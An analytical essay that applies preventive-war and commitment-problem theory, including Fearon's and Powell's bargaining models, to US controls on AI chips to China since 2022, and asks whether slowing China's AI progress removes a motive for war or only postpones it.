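# Power Shifts, the Commitment Problem and Chip Denial: Does Slowing a Rival's AI Remove the Motive for War or Postpone It?

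## Preventive war, power transitions and the controls on AI chips

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to face a stronger rival later. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, partly because American officials expect AI to make China's armed forces more capable. The officials who explained these controls spoke of military modernisation and technological leads, not of attacking China, but the theory of preventive war is still relevant to the policy. If withholding chips keeps China from gaining the strength that Washington fears, it removes one reason for a later attack. If it only slows China down, that reason may return some years later, and in the meantime China has a grievance and possibly its own motive to attack.

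A *power shift* is a change over time in each state's chance of winning a war against the other. The *rising state* is gaining relative power, and the *declining state* is losing it. A declining state may still be the stronger of the two, and its forces may be growing, if its rival's are growing faster. *Compute* is the processing power available for training and running AI models. *Chip denial* means export controls and related rules intended to keep a rival from getting advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote access to the chips. The *denying state* imposes these rules, and the *denied state* is their target.

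Most modern theories of preventive war also rest on the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. A rising state can promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Formal models analyze this problem using the *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful settlements that both states prefer to fighting.

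### Prevention and preemption

A state attacks preemptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. Israel's air force did this in June 1967, striking Egyptian airfields when Israeli leaders believed that an Arab attack was close. Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor in Iraq was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel wanted to stop it from building one.

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), classes the 1967 raid as preemptive and the reactor raid as preventive. He adds that the distinction applies to anything from a single air strike to all-out war. A strike on a rival's data centres or chip factories would therefore count as preventive, just as an invasion would. Leaders who preempt may prefer peace, but they think war is coming anyway and hope to gain by striking first, whereas leaders who act preventively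 want the fight soon and would call it off only for enormous concessions.

### Levy's account of the preventive motive

In 1987, Levy treated prevention as a motive for war, which may be one cause among several. In a later restatement, *Preventive War*, he avoids treating preventive wars as a class. The label would fit if the motive alone were enough to produce a war, but he can think of no such case. The motive arises when leaders see their state's military power declining relative to a rival's. They fear that they will lose bargaining leverage, face growing demands from the rival, and risk war on worse terms. The specific dispute between the two states is secondary.

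In Levy's 1987 article, the strength of the motive for preventive war depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a future war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with acceptable losses. Leaders' appetite for risk, the military's influence on policy and political insecurity at home also affect the motive. A higher chance of winning now generally strengthens it, which Levy uses to explain why weak states rarely start preventive wars. But a state with an enormous advantage over a small, growing opponent is in no immediate danger and has little reason to hurry.

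Chip denial most directly affects the speed of the decline. According to Levy's restatement, speed matters because leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise treat a fast rise as a sign of a large one, and because a fast rise leaves them little time to arm, find allies or seek an accommodation. Slower growth in China's compute would ease both pressures. It would not by itself determine how far behind the United States might eventually fall, or whether it would stay behind. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gain in power to be temporary, and Levy regards this expectation as the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

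Small power shifts can also be dangerous if they carry the rival over a military threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Levy lists technological breakthroughs among the sudden steps that can create a motive for preventive war, and warns that the usual statistics on armies, economies and populations miss them. A strike against such a step is worth less if the target can rebuild within a few years.

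Declining states often do not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop first the Soviet Union and then China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Part of Levy's explanation is that a state has less need of war if it can protect its future in other ways, such as seeking allies, building up its arms or reviving its economy. He acknowledges that the literature is more a collection of separate hypotheses than a developed theory. One can tell from it whether each factor makes war more or less likely, but not how much of that factor would lead to war.

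### Power transition theory

Levy thinks the danger of war comes mainly from the declining state, whereas the older power transition theory places it in the rising one. A.F.K. Organski set out the theory in the textbook *World Politics* and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They describe world politics as a hierarchy headed by one dominant state, with an international order that suits that state and its friends. Because countries industrialise at different times, a large latecomer can grow faster than the leader and close the gap. While the gap is wide, peace is likely because the challenger would lose a war and the leader doesn't need one. War becomes more likely near parity, when a challenger that dislikes the existing order has a real chance of changing it by force. Organski expected that the challenger would usually start the war.

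A state that grows stronger every year has reason to delay war, since it can fight on better terms later or get what it wants without fighting. Organski suggested that a rapid rise might itself make a challenger more willing to go to war. Levy replies in his 1987 article that this effect matters less than the effect of a shrinking lead on the stronger state.

The outbreak of war in 1914 fits either theory, depending on which pair of states one compares. Germany was the challenger relative to Britain but the declining state relative to Russia. German commanders feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a two-front war against Russia and France. Levy notes that the choice of leader and challenger depends on the region and on how one defines power. Asking who moved first does not help much either. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, holds that German leaders wanted war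 to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that others would be blamed. Other historians dispute Fischer's reading, but a state with a preventive motive may still prefer provoking a war to starting one.

If China is catching up, Levy's reasoning implies that the danger of war comes from the United States. Chip denial should then reduce that danger, at least while American leaders believe the controls work. Under Organski's reasoning, the danger comes from China, and chip denial has a mixed effect. It delays the point at which China could hope to win a war, but it also gives China a new reason to resent the US-led order.

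### Chip denial as economic prevention

Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force but acknowledges that states also try to forestall decline by other means, including containment and economic renewal. Export controls are an economic form of prevention in this sense. Like a preventive attack, they are meant to limit what a rival will be able to do in future, but they work by restricting trade.

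In *Economic containment as a strategy of Great Power competition* (2019), Dong Jung Kim defines economic containment as the use of economic policies to weaken a target's material capacity to start military aggression. He contrasts it with economic sanctions, which aim to influence the target's behaviour on a specific issue. A government that imposes sanctions offers to lift them when the target does what it wants. In *Compound Containment* (2022), Kim observes that economic containment may come with no clear demand, or with demands that the target cannot accept. Such measures are hard to remove because, if the problem is the target's strength, a change in its policy does not solve it.

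Kim's book is about a leading power that already contains a challenger by military means and is deciding whether to add economic restrictions. He notes that many scholars and officials find military containment attractive because it is less risky and costly than preventive war. Cutting trade hurts both sides, so a leading power should choose economic restrictions when they would hurt the challenger more than itself. This depends mainly on who else each side can trade with. If the challenger can buy elsewhere and the leading power cannot replace its trade with the challenger, the leading power does better not to restrict trade. Kim uses this reasoning to explain why the United States restricted trade with Japan between 1939 and 1941 and with the Soviet Union between 1947 and 1950, while Britain largely kept trading with Germany before 1914. He tests his explanation against two others: that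 companies with a stake in the trade block restrictions, and that leaders hold back because they believe trade promotes peace.

In the book, published in March 2022, Kim judged that broad commercial restrictions on China were unlikely to be a workable option for the United States in the foreseeable future. Seven months later, Washington imposed the first of the present chip controls. The two can be reconciled because Kim was writing about the bulk of trade, where China had other partners. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal note on the new rule, pointed out that every high-end chip had some connection to the United States and that China had no homemade substitute of equal quality, so Kim's condition held for this one product. He would still regard chip denial alone as a partial measure, because in his view ordinary trade also makes a rival richer and so adds to its military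 power.

### The controls since October 2022

The official aim changed shortly before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, given on 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022) dropped the "sliding scale", his term for the older practice of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In a second remark about a rival's capacity, he described the restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time.

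The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect that day and the limits on advanced computing chips on 21 October. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. Officials justified the restrictions on such chips by citing their use in weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. These are complaints about conduct, but the announcement named no step Beijing could take to have the chip controls lifted. A companion measure looked more like a sanction, because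 it threatened Chinese companies with tighter restrictions if their government prevented American inspectors from checking where exported goods had gone.

The Biden administration then tightened the controls in two rounds. The bureau published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on 25 October 2023. From 17 November, companies based in China needed a licence for advanced chips even at their foreign subsidiaries. The bureau reaffirmed this requirement on 31 May 2026, according to the trade-law bulletin *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The second round, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), appeared on 5 December 2024 and added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, which is important for advanced computing. According to the bureau's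 summary, the aim was to "impair the capability" of certain destinations to produce advanced chips. On 15 January 2025 the outgoing administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would not. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and American allies, which lends some support to the business-interest explanation that Kim tried to improve on. The administration also changed course on sales to China itself. It halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with the American limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 30 September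 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, and on 10 November it suspended that rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The main loosening took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. It now decides case by case under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), provided that American customers do not go short and that shipments of a product to China are at most half of those to American customers. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), citing a House of Representatives committee, dates the first approval to December 2025, before the change.

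The January rule's stated aims were to maintain American technological superiority and to keep the computing capabilities of the buyer's country from exceeding those of the United States. These aims are much less demanding than Sullivan's and closer to the sliding scale he had abandoned. The reversals also fit poorly with Kim's expectation that such measures are hard to remove.

In November 2026 the bureau moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which the rules on physical shipments had not covered. It announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November; "super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced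 chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will supply a significant volume of compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

Officials wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, and listed weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. The bureau will judge licence applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops. Data centres that served companies from these countries on a significant scale before 19 November have 90 days from that date to obtain a licence.

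## How a coming power shift can make war pay

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would end in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. He argues that an explanation of war must show why the two sides missed a bargain that would have spared them both the destruction, not just that a state stood to gain from fighting.

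He illustrates the point with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each player can therefore expect $30 from war, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both. This bargaining range exists because war is costly, and it widens as the cost rises.

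The argument rests on three assumptions. First, each state has some true probability of winning, even if the states disagree about what it is. Second, leaders do not prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. Third, the states can divide whatever is in dispute, or one can compensate the other with money or other favours. Fearon considers none of these assumptions especially demanding. Even sovereignty over an island, which looks indivisible, might be exchanged for money. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

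Bad information can still keep the players from seeing that a bargain would leave both better off than war. If each is sure of winning, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. In 1904 Russian leaders believed that their forces would almost certainly beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder, and Russian leaders had no reason to believe mere assurances about the quality of Japan's army.

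The commitment problem can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a historical reason for taking it seriously. If ignorance caused wars, learning more about an opponent should make a settlement easier. But after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more confident about what Hitler wanted and more willing to fight him. Powell acknowledges that there was great uncertainty in the 1930s, but argues that Britain was unwilling to satisfy Hitler's demands even once it understood them.

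### The condition for preventive war

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, forever. Leaders value next year's benefit at d times this year's, where d is a number below 1, the following year's at d times d, and so on. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d) today, or 10 if d = 0.9.

If the states fight, the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. The declining state wins a war begun in year t with probability p(t), and the fighting causes it a one-time loss of c. War in year t is therefore worth p(t)/(1 − d) − c to the declining state.

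In Fearon's model, the rising state proposes a division each year and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Next year, after the power shift, the rising state will offer only as much as it needs to prevent a war. That leaves the declining state with what fighting would then be worth, p(t+1)/(1 − d) − c. This year, the most the rising state can do is hand over the entire benefit, worth 1. So the declining state fights now if:

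p(t)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × [p(t+1)/(1 − d) − c]

The left side is the value of war now, and the right side is the best peace that the rising state can credibly offer.

As an invented example, suppose d is 0.9, c is 1, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.70 this year to 0.50 next year and stays there. War now is worth 0.70/0.1 − 1 = 6. War next year would be worth 0.50/0.1 − 1 = 4, or 3.6 in today's terms. The best peace is therefore worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than 6, so the declining state attacks.

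Suppose war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 1, so that fighting now is worth 0.30/0.1 − 1 = 2 to it. Both states would then do better with a permanent split that gave the declining state 0.7 a year and the rising state 0.3, which would be worth 7 and 3, against 6 and 2 from fighting. But from next year the rising state could get 0.6 a year by bargaining, and even a war would be worth 4 to it, more than the 3 from keeping to the split. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust a promise to keep the split.

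Fearon writes the condition using the rising state's odds: d times its later odds, minus its present odds, must exceed c(1 − d)². In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.01, so the condition is met.

Raising the cost of war, c, discourages war less than one might expect. A higher c makes war less attractive now, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight next year, so the state can expect worse terms from peace too.

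| Cost of war to the declining state (c) | Value of war now | Best credible peace | Does war pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | No |

When c reaches 5, fighting next year is worth nothing to the declining state, so the rising state can take the whole benefit from then on. It cannot take more than that, because the declining state can always accept a share of zero and avoid the cost of war. As c rises above 5, the best peace is still worth 1 to the declining state, but fighting now is worth less and less. At c = 6, war is no longer better than peace.

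A cost of 6 is 60 per cent of what is at stake. Fearon measures costs relative to what the states are fighting over, so c can be large because a war would be devastating or because they have little to fight over. A nuclear war between the United States and China would plausibly cost either of them more than 60 per cent of the value of anything they dispute. A limited strike would cost much less if it stayed limited, but it would also achieve less than a war does in the model, which settles the dispute for good, because a country can rebuild a bombed data centre.

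### Fear of a worse peace

The declining state in this example fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. This differs from the usual account, including part of Levy's, in which leaders fight now to avoid a worse war later. In the model, no later war occurs because the weakened state concedes each time. Fearon cites the 1991 war over Kuwait. He writes that even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over a country that depended on imports. An American government worried about Chinese AI could likewise have a preventive motive without expecting an attack on American soil, if it foresaw demands over Taiwan or trade that it could no longer refuse.

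Fearon assumes that each state understands the other's aims perfectly and that neither enjoys conquest for its own sake, so the problem doesn't depend on mistrust of the rival's character. In his example, Russian leaders before 1914 feared a preventive attack by Germany and Austria-Hungary, and might have wished to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered the Austro-Hungarian Empire. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy there, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its leaders had intended. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

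The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. It cannot do that, because next year it will be better off giving way than fighting.

It is unclear how often this mechanism has caused a war by itself. Fearon considers preventive motives more common and important than preemptive ones, and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Yet even for 1914, he does not say that preventive logic produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The prospect of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war, and misjudgments about who would fight helped bring it about. This is close to the view Fearon attributes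 to Levy, that preventive motives alone are rarely enough to cause a war.

### Powell's general condition

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the offers and so keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. The result depends heavily on this assumption. In the example, war after the shift would be worth 4 to each state, while the whole benefit is worth 10, so peace saves 2. If the declining state could count on receiving about 78 per cent of that saving, it would be willing to wait.

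Powell's condition does not depend on who makes the offers. He starts from the least that each state can secure by fighting, since neither will ever settle for less. Let R(t) be that amount for the rising state in year t and D(t) the amount for the declining state, and let B be the total value of the benefit, 1/(1 − d). However generous it feels today, the rising state cannot credibly promise to leave itself with less than R(t+1) next year. The most it can offer is therefore 1 now and B − R(t+1) later. War follows if D(t) is greater than 1 + d × [B − R(t+1)], which Powell rearranges as:

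d × R(t+1) − R(t) > B − [R(t) + D(t)]

The left side is the rising state's gain in power over one period, measured by how much more it could get by fighting. The right side is the saving from peace, which is the total benefit to be shared minus what the two states could get by fighting. When the gain is larger than the saving, no division of the benefit can prevent war.

The example fails this harder test. If war costs each state 1, the left side is 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2. Put another way, the best credible offer rises from 4.6 to 6.4, more than the 6 the declining state expects from war. Powell describes his condition as sufficient, meaning war is certain when it holds but may still happen when it does not. With the other numbers unchanged, war would follow whoever made the offers if the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.70 by more than about 24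 percentage points in one year. A fall of between about 4 and 24 points would lead to war only if the rising state could keep enough of the saving from avoiding war.

Powell's test also includes the rising state's own cost of war, which Fearon's condition omits. In the example, war becomes certain if that cost is below about 0.56. A state that would suffer badly in a war has less to gain by fighting later, so its promises of moderation are more credible. Real diplomacy has no rule about who makes the offers, and nobody knows how Washington and Beijing would divide the gains from avoiding a war, so for an actual crisis the two conditions are better read as the ends of a range.

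Powell also models the losses from war differently. Fearon subtracts a fixed amount once, which becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as leaders grow more patient. With very patient leaders, his condition for war therefore holds for almost any lasting shift in power. Powell objects to the same feature in a related 1996 model by Fearon, and assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of whatever the states are dividing. For very patient states, he finds that war follows if the shift in the chance of winning exceeds the fraction destroyed divided by the fraction that survives. If war destroys a tenth of the benefit, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

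Fearon uses the same condition to explain preemption. When striking first improves a state's odds of winning, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to strike first, which is itself a power shift. If war destroys a tenth of the benefit and the states are very patient, bargaining is bound to fail when a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked, the same figure as before. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars this directly. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

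### Why the shift must be both large and fast

The example shows why the pace of a power shift matters as well as its size. War is worth 6 to the declining state this year, and the option of fighting next year is worth 3.6 in today's terms, so the state loses 2.4 by waiting. The rising state can compensate it with at most one year's benefit, which is worth 1. Without a power shift, the declining state would lose only 0.6 by waiting, and an ordinary share of the benefit would make up for that.

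A small shift does not create the problem, even if it is sudden. If the declining state's odds fell from 0.70 to 0.67, the best peace would be worth 6.13, slightly more than war. A large shift does not create the problem either if it is slow enough, because the rising state gets a new benefit each year that it can hand over to make up for that year's loss. The total fall in the odds may be the same as in a sudden shift, though a slow shift that continues for decades raises difficulties of its own. This also explains more exactly why Levy emphasizes speed. A fast rise leaves the rising state too little time to compensate the declining state.

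Levy's warning about military thresholds also has a counterpart in a formal model. States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights or the fortified borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand. This gives the state a reason to refuse from the start, as Finland did in 1939 when Stalin asked for some small islands near Leningrad. But Powell reports that in Fearon's 1996 model, states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, because at every step giving up a little more is no worse than war. Fighting becomes possible only when a particular piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, produces a jump in the odds.

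Selling advanced chips to a rival as part of a settlement strengthens the rival, as ceding territory would. By this reasoning, gradual sales would be dangerous only if some quantity of compute carried the buyer across a threshold.

Powell also describes how war can start without a power shift. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would cost less than deterring the rival indefinitely. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms burden "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two very patient states must spend a larger fraction of their combined resources on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war. Slowing a rival's growth would not weaken this motive unless it also reduced what the two sides had to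 spend on deterrence.

### Investments that a rival can see

Fearon takes the power shift as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dispute this in *Known Unknowns* (2014), arguing that most shifts large and fast enough to threaten peace come from a government's decision to build up its military power, not from uneven economic growth. Kocher, who was their colleague at Yale, explains their argument in plain language in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (2013). In the 1980s the economies of West Germany and Japan grew quickly compared with America's, but neither country built nuclear weapons or a powerful military, and Washington never considered them security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position within a few years.

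If a power shift depends on a government choosing to invest in new weapons, a rival can try to deter the investment. New weapons take years to build, so a stronger state that sees the work begin can attack before it is finished. The government knows this and does not start. Kocher concludes that when investments are fully visible, the commitment problem "actually never causes war", because the threat of attack prevents the shift that would have created the problem.

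The earlier numbers, which are not Debs and Monteiro's, can illustrate this. Suppose that the declining state's odds will stay at 0.70 unless the other state makes a secret or open investment that cuts them to 0.50 next year. If the other state does not invest, it can hold the declining state to 6 and keep 4 for itself. If it invests openly, the declining state attacks and the investor is left with 2, so it has no reason to invest openly. If it invests in secret and nobody notices, it gets 0.4 this year and 0.6 a year afterwards, worth 5.8 in total. That is more than the 4 it gets without investing, so it is tempted to invest if it can hide the investment.

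The declining state knows about this temptation and has to act on suspicion. If the other state offers it the entire benefit this year to keep the peace, accepting is worth 6.4 if the other state has not secretly invested and 4.6 if it has, while attacking is worth 6 either way. Attacking is therefore the better choice once the declining state thinks the chance of a hidden investment is above about 22 per cent. If its losses from war are 5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent. With either threshold, it will often attack a state that has not invested.

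Debs and Monteiro interpret the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme. In Kocher's summary, such uncertainty can lead to preventive war whether or not the target is trying to change the balance of power. Denials do not remove this uncertainty, because a state would make them either way. Iran insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful, but it would have said the same if it had been building a bomb.

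According to a comment under Kocher's post, the political scientist David Lake objected that American officials in 2002 and 2003 were not uncertain, since practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. This is a fair complaint about the word "uncertainty", but it weakens the argument less, because leaders who are sure of something false will attack even more readily than leaders who merely suspect it. The theory requires that an innocent state be unable to prove its innocence, and Iraq failed to prove its own.

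The claim that visibility prevents war has a limit that matters more for the United States and China. A threat to attack deters an investment only if the declining state would be better off attacking than allowing the investment. In the table above, it is no longer better off attacking when war costs it 6 or more. A nuclear-armed state can then invest openly, and its rival will neither deter the investment nor go to war over it.

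Kocher found the argument reassuring about China. A country can cross the nuclear threshold only once, and China did so in 1964. He thought China could arguably already beat the United States in a land war in Asia. Without considering AI, he saw only one large shift left to worry about, a Chinese navy able to project power around the world, which would take decades to build in full view.

### Data centres and training runs

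AI depends on investment that is partly visible to rivals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage points out that the computing sites used to train leading models need a great deal of construction and electricity. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Governments can therefore form a reasonable estimate of how much computing power a rival has.

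They know much less about how it is being used. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, happens inside machines that can do many other things. Brundage thinks outward signs alone are unlikely to show whether a site is doing civilian or military work. Counting chips also misses improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Even ownership can be unclear, since a company may rent machines in another country, the practice that the American rule of November 2026 tries to restrict. Brundage cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report on Chinese companies that flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round the chip controls.

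In Debs and Monteiro's terms, data centres are a visible investment and training runs are a hidden one. A state that fears a power shift can see a rival building the capacity for one, but not whether the shift is under way. It could threaten to attack over the data centres themselves, but they also run search engines and office software, so it would be demanding that the rival give up an ordinary industry. If it threatens to attack only over military training runs, it has to guess when one is happening. That is closer to the position of the United States in 2003, when it had to guess whether Iraq had weapons programmes, than to that of a state watching a rival build a navy.

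Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, explain why inspections would not easily settle the matter. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Military and civilian AI look almost identical from outside, so a useful inspection would have to examine algorithms, training data and how armed forces use them. A government that revealed all this to prove its innocence would give away military and commercial secrets. Brundage is more hopeful that special hardware could confirm how chips are being used without revealing much else, but he describes this as work still to be done.

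Vaynman and Volpe expect that governments should learn of major AI breakthroughs elsewhere fairly soon after they happen, because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise what they achieve. That would reduce the danger of a long-hidden lead. It would not help much with the decision that matters in the bargaining models, which is whether to attack before the breakthrough, because a government that learns of it afterwards has already lost that chance. They also acknowledge that the open commercial side of AI could serve as cover for military work.

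In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that both of Fearon's explanations, private information and commitment problems, add to the risk of war before one state develops an AI far more capable than people. He considers the commitment problem the greater danger. The two are hard to separate for training runs, because better information about a rival's training would let a state avoid attacking over a project that did not exist, but would confirm that it had reason to attack if the project did exist and would shift power far enough.

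## Whether AI could shift power enough to tempt a state to attack

Slowing China's progress in AI can remove an American motive for attack only if that progress would otherwise have created one. Whether China's progress would create a motive depends on how much AI changes each side's chance of winning a war, how quickly, and for how long. It also depends on the losses a war would bring and the chance that an attack would stop the rival's progress. Most writing on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and some also considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

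### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, is the most direct study of this question. It examines whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. It assumes that rapid progress towards AGI will continue and considers the political results, so its conclusions do not rest on doubts about the technology.

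Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, how well each way of preventing it would work, what each would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as armed attack. Three of these variables have counterparts in Fearon's model: the fall in the declining state's odds, its cost of war, and the worse peace it will have to accept later. The effectiveness of an attack has no counterpart, because war in the model never merely delays the rival.

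Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the second finding is about preventive attacks, a wider term that would cover a single strike on a data centre. Both findings are judgments about imagined cases, since no state has fought over AGI. According to a passage that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

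Judging by the bargaining models, defending a monopoly could be the stronger motive, because a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and what a rival would gain from it, while a state that fears a rival's future AGI has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better weapons than before, which would reduce its losses in an attack and make the attack more likely to succeed.

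This finding matters for chip denial because the state denying chips is the one trying to stay ahead. If American companies reached AGI while the controls kept China from following, the United States would have a monopoly and, by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, would be the more likely attacker. It would have little reason to attack while the controls were working, but it would have a motive if China came close to AGI despite them. Without the controls, China might reach AGI at about the same time, leaving no monopoly to defend. Chip denial could therefore make China less likely to catch up but give the United States more to lose if it does.

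Denial may also strengthen the weaker motive, a laggard's wish to prevent a monopoly. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state can race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power conflict only if its adversaries don't know what is at stake, can't detect the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. The last condition requires a close race, so controls that widen the American lead weaken one of China's reasons to hold off attacking.

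### Which state is declining

The United States has far more compute than China, but that lead does not show which state is rising. Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2, and a year later they have 20 and 5. The ratio between them has fallen from five to four, while the gap has grown from 8 units to 15. If relative military strength depends on the ratio, the United States is the declining state. If some decisive capability requires a total of 15 units, the United States gets it first, and China is the declining state until it catches up.

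Other measures give different answers. RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as a pentathlon whose events include developing AGI, gaining military power from AI and adopting AI throughout the economy. The research group Epoch AI puts the American lead in model quality at "months", according to *鲁莽至极* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. A lead that short is easy to lose, so American officials who watch this measure have reason to fear that a rival will catch up.

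China may be the rising state in AI adoption even if its best models remain behind. According to the bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. Military use is harder for outsiders to judge because, as Brundage pointed out, the same data centres can do civilian or military work.

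It also matters whether China is trying to win the race to AGI. Jacob Stokes, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But he also found that it is not the guiding goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government that does not expect AGI to be decisive has less reason to see a rival's lead in it as its own decline.

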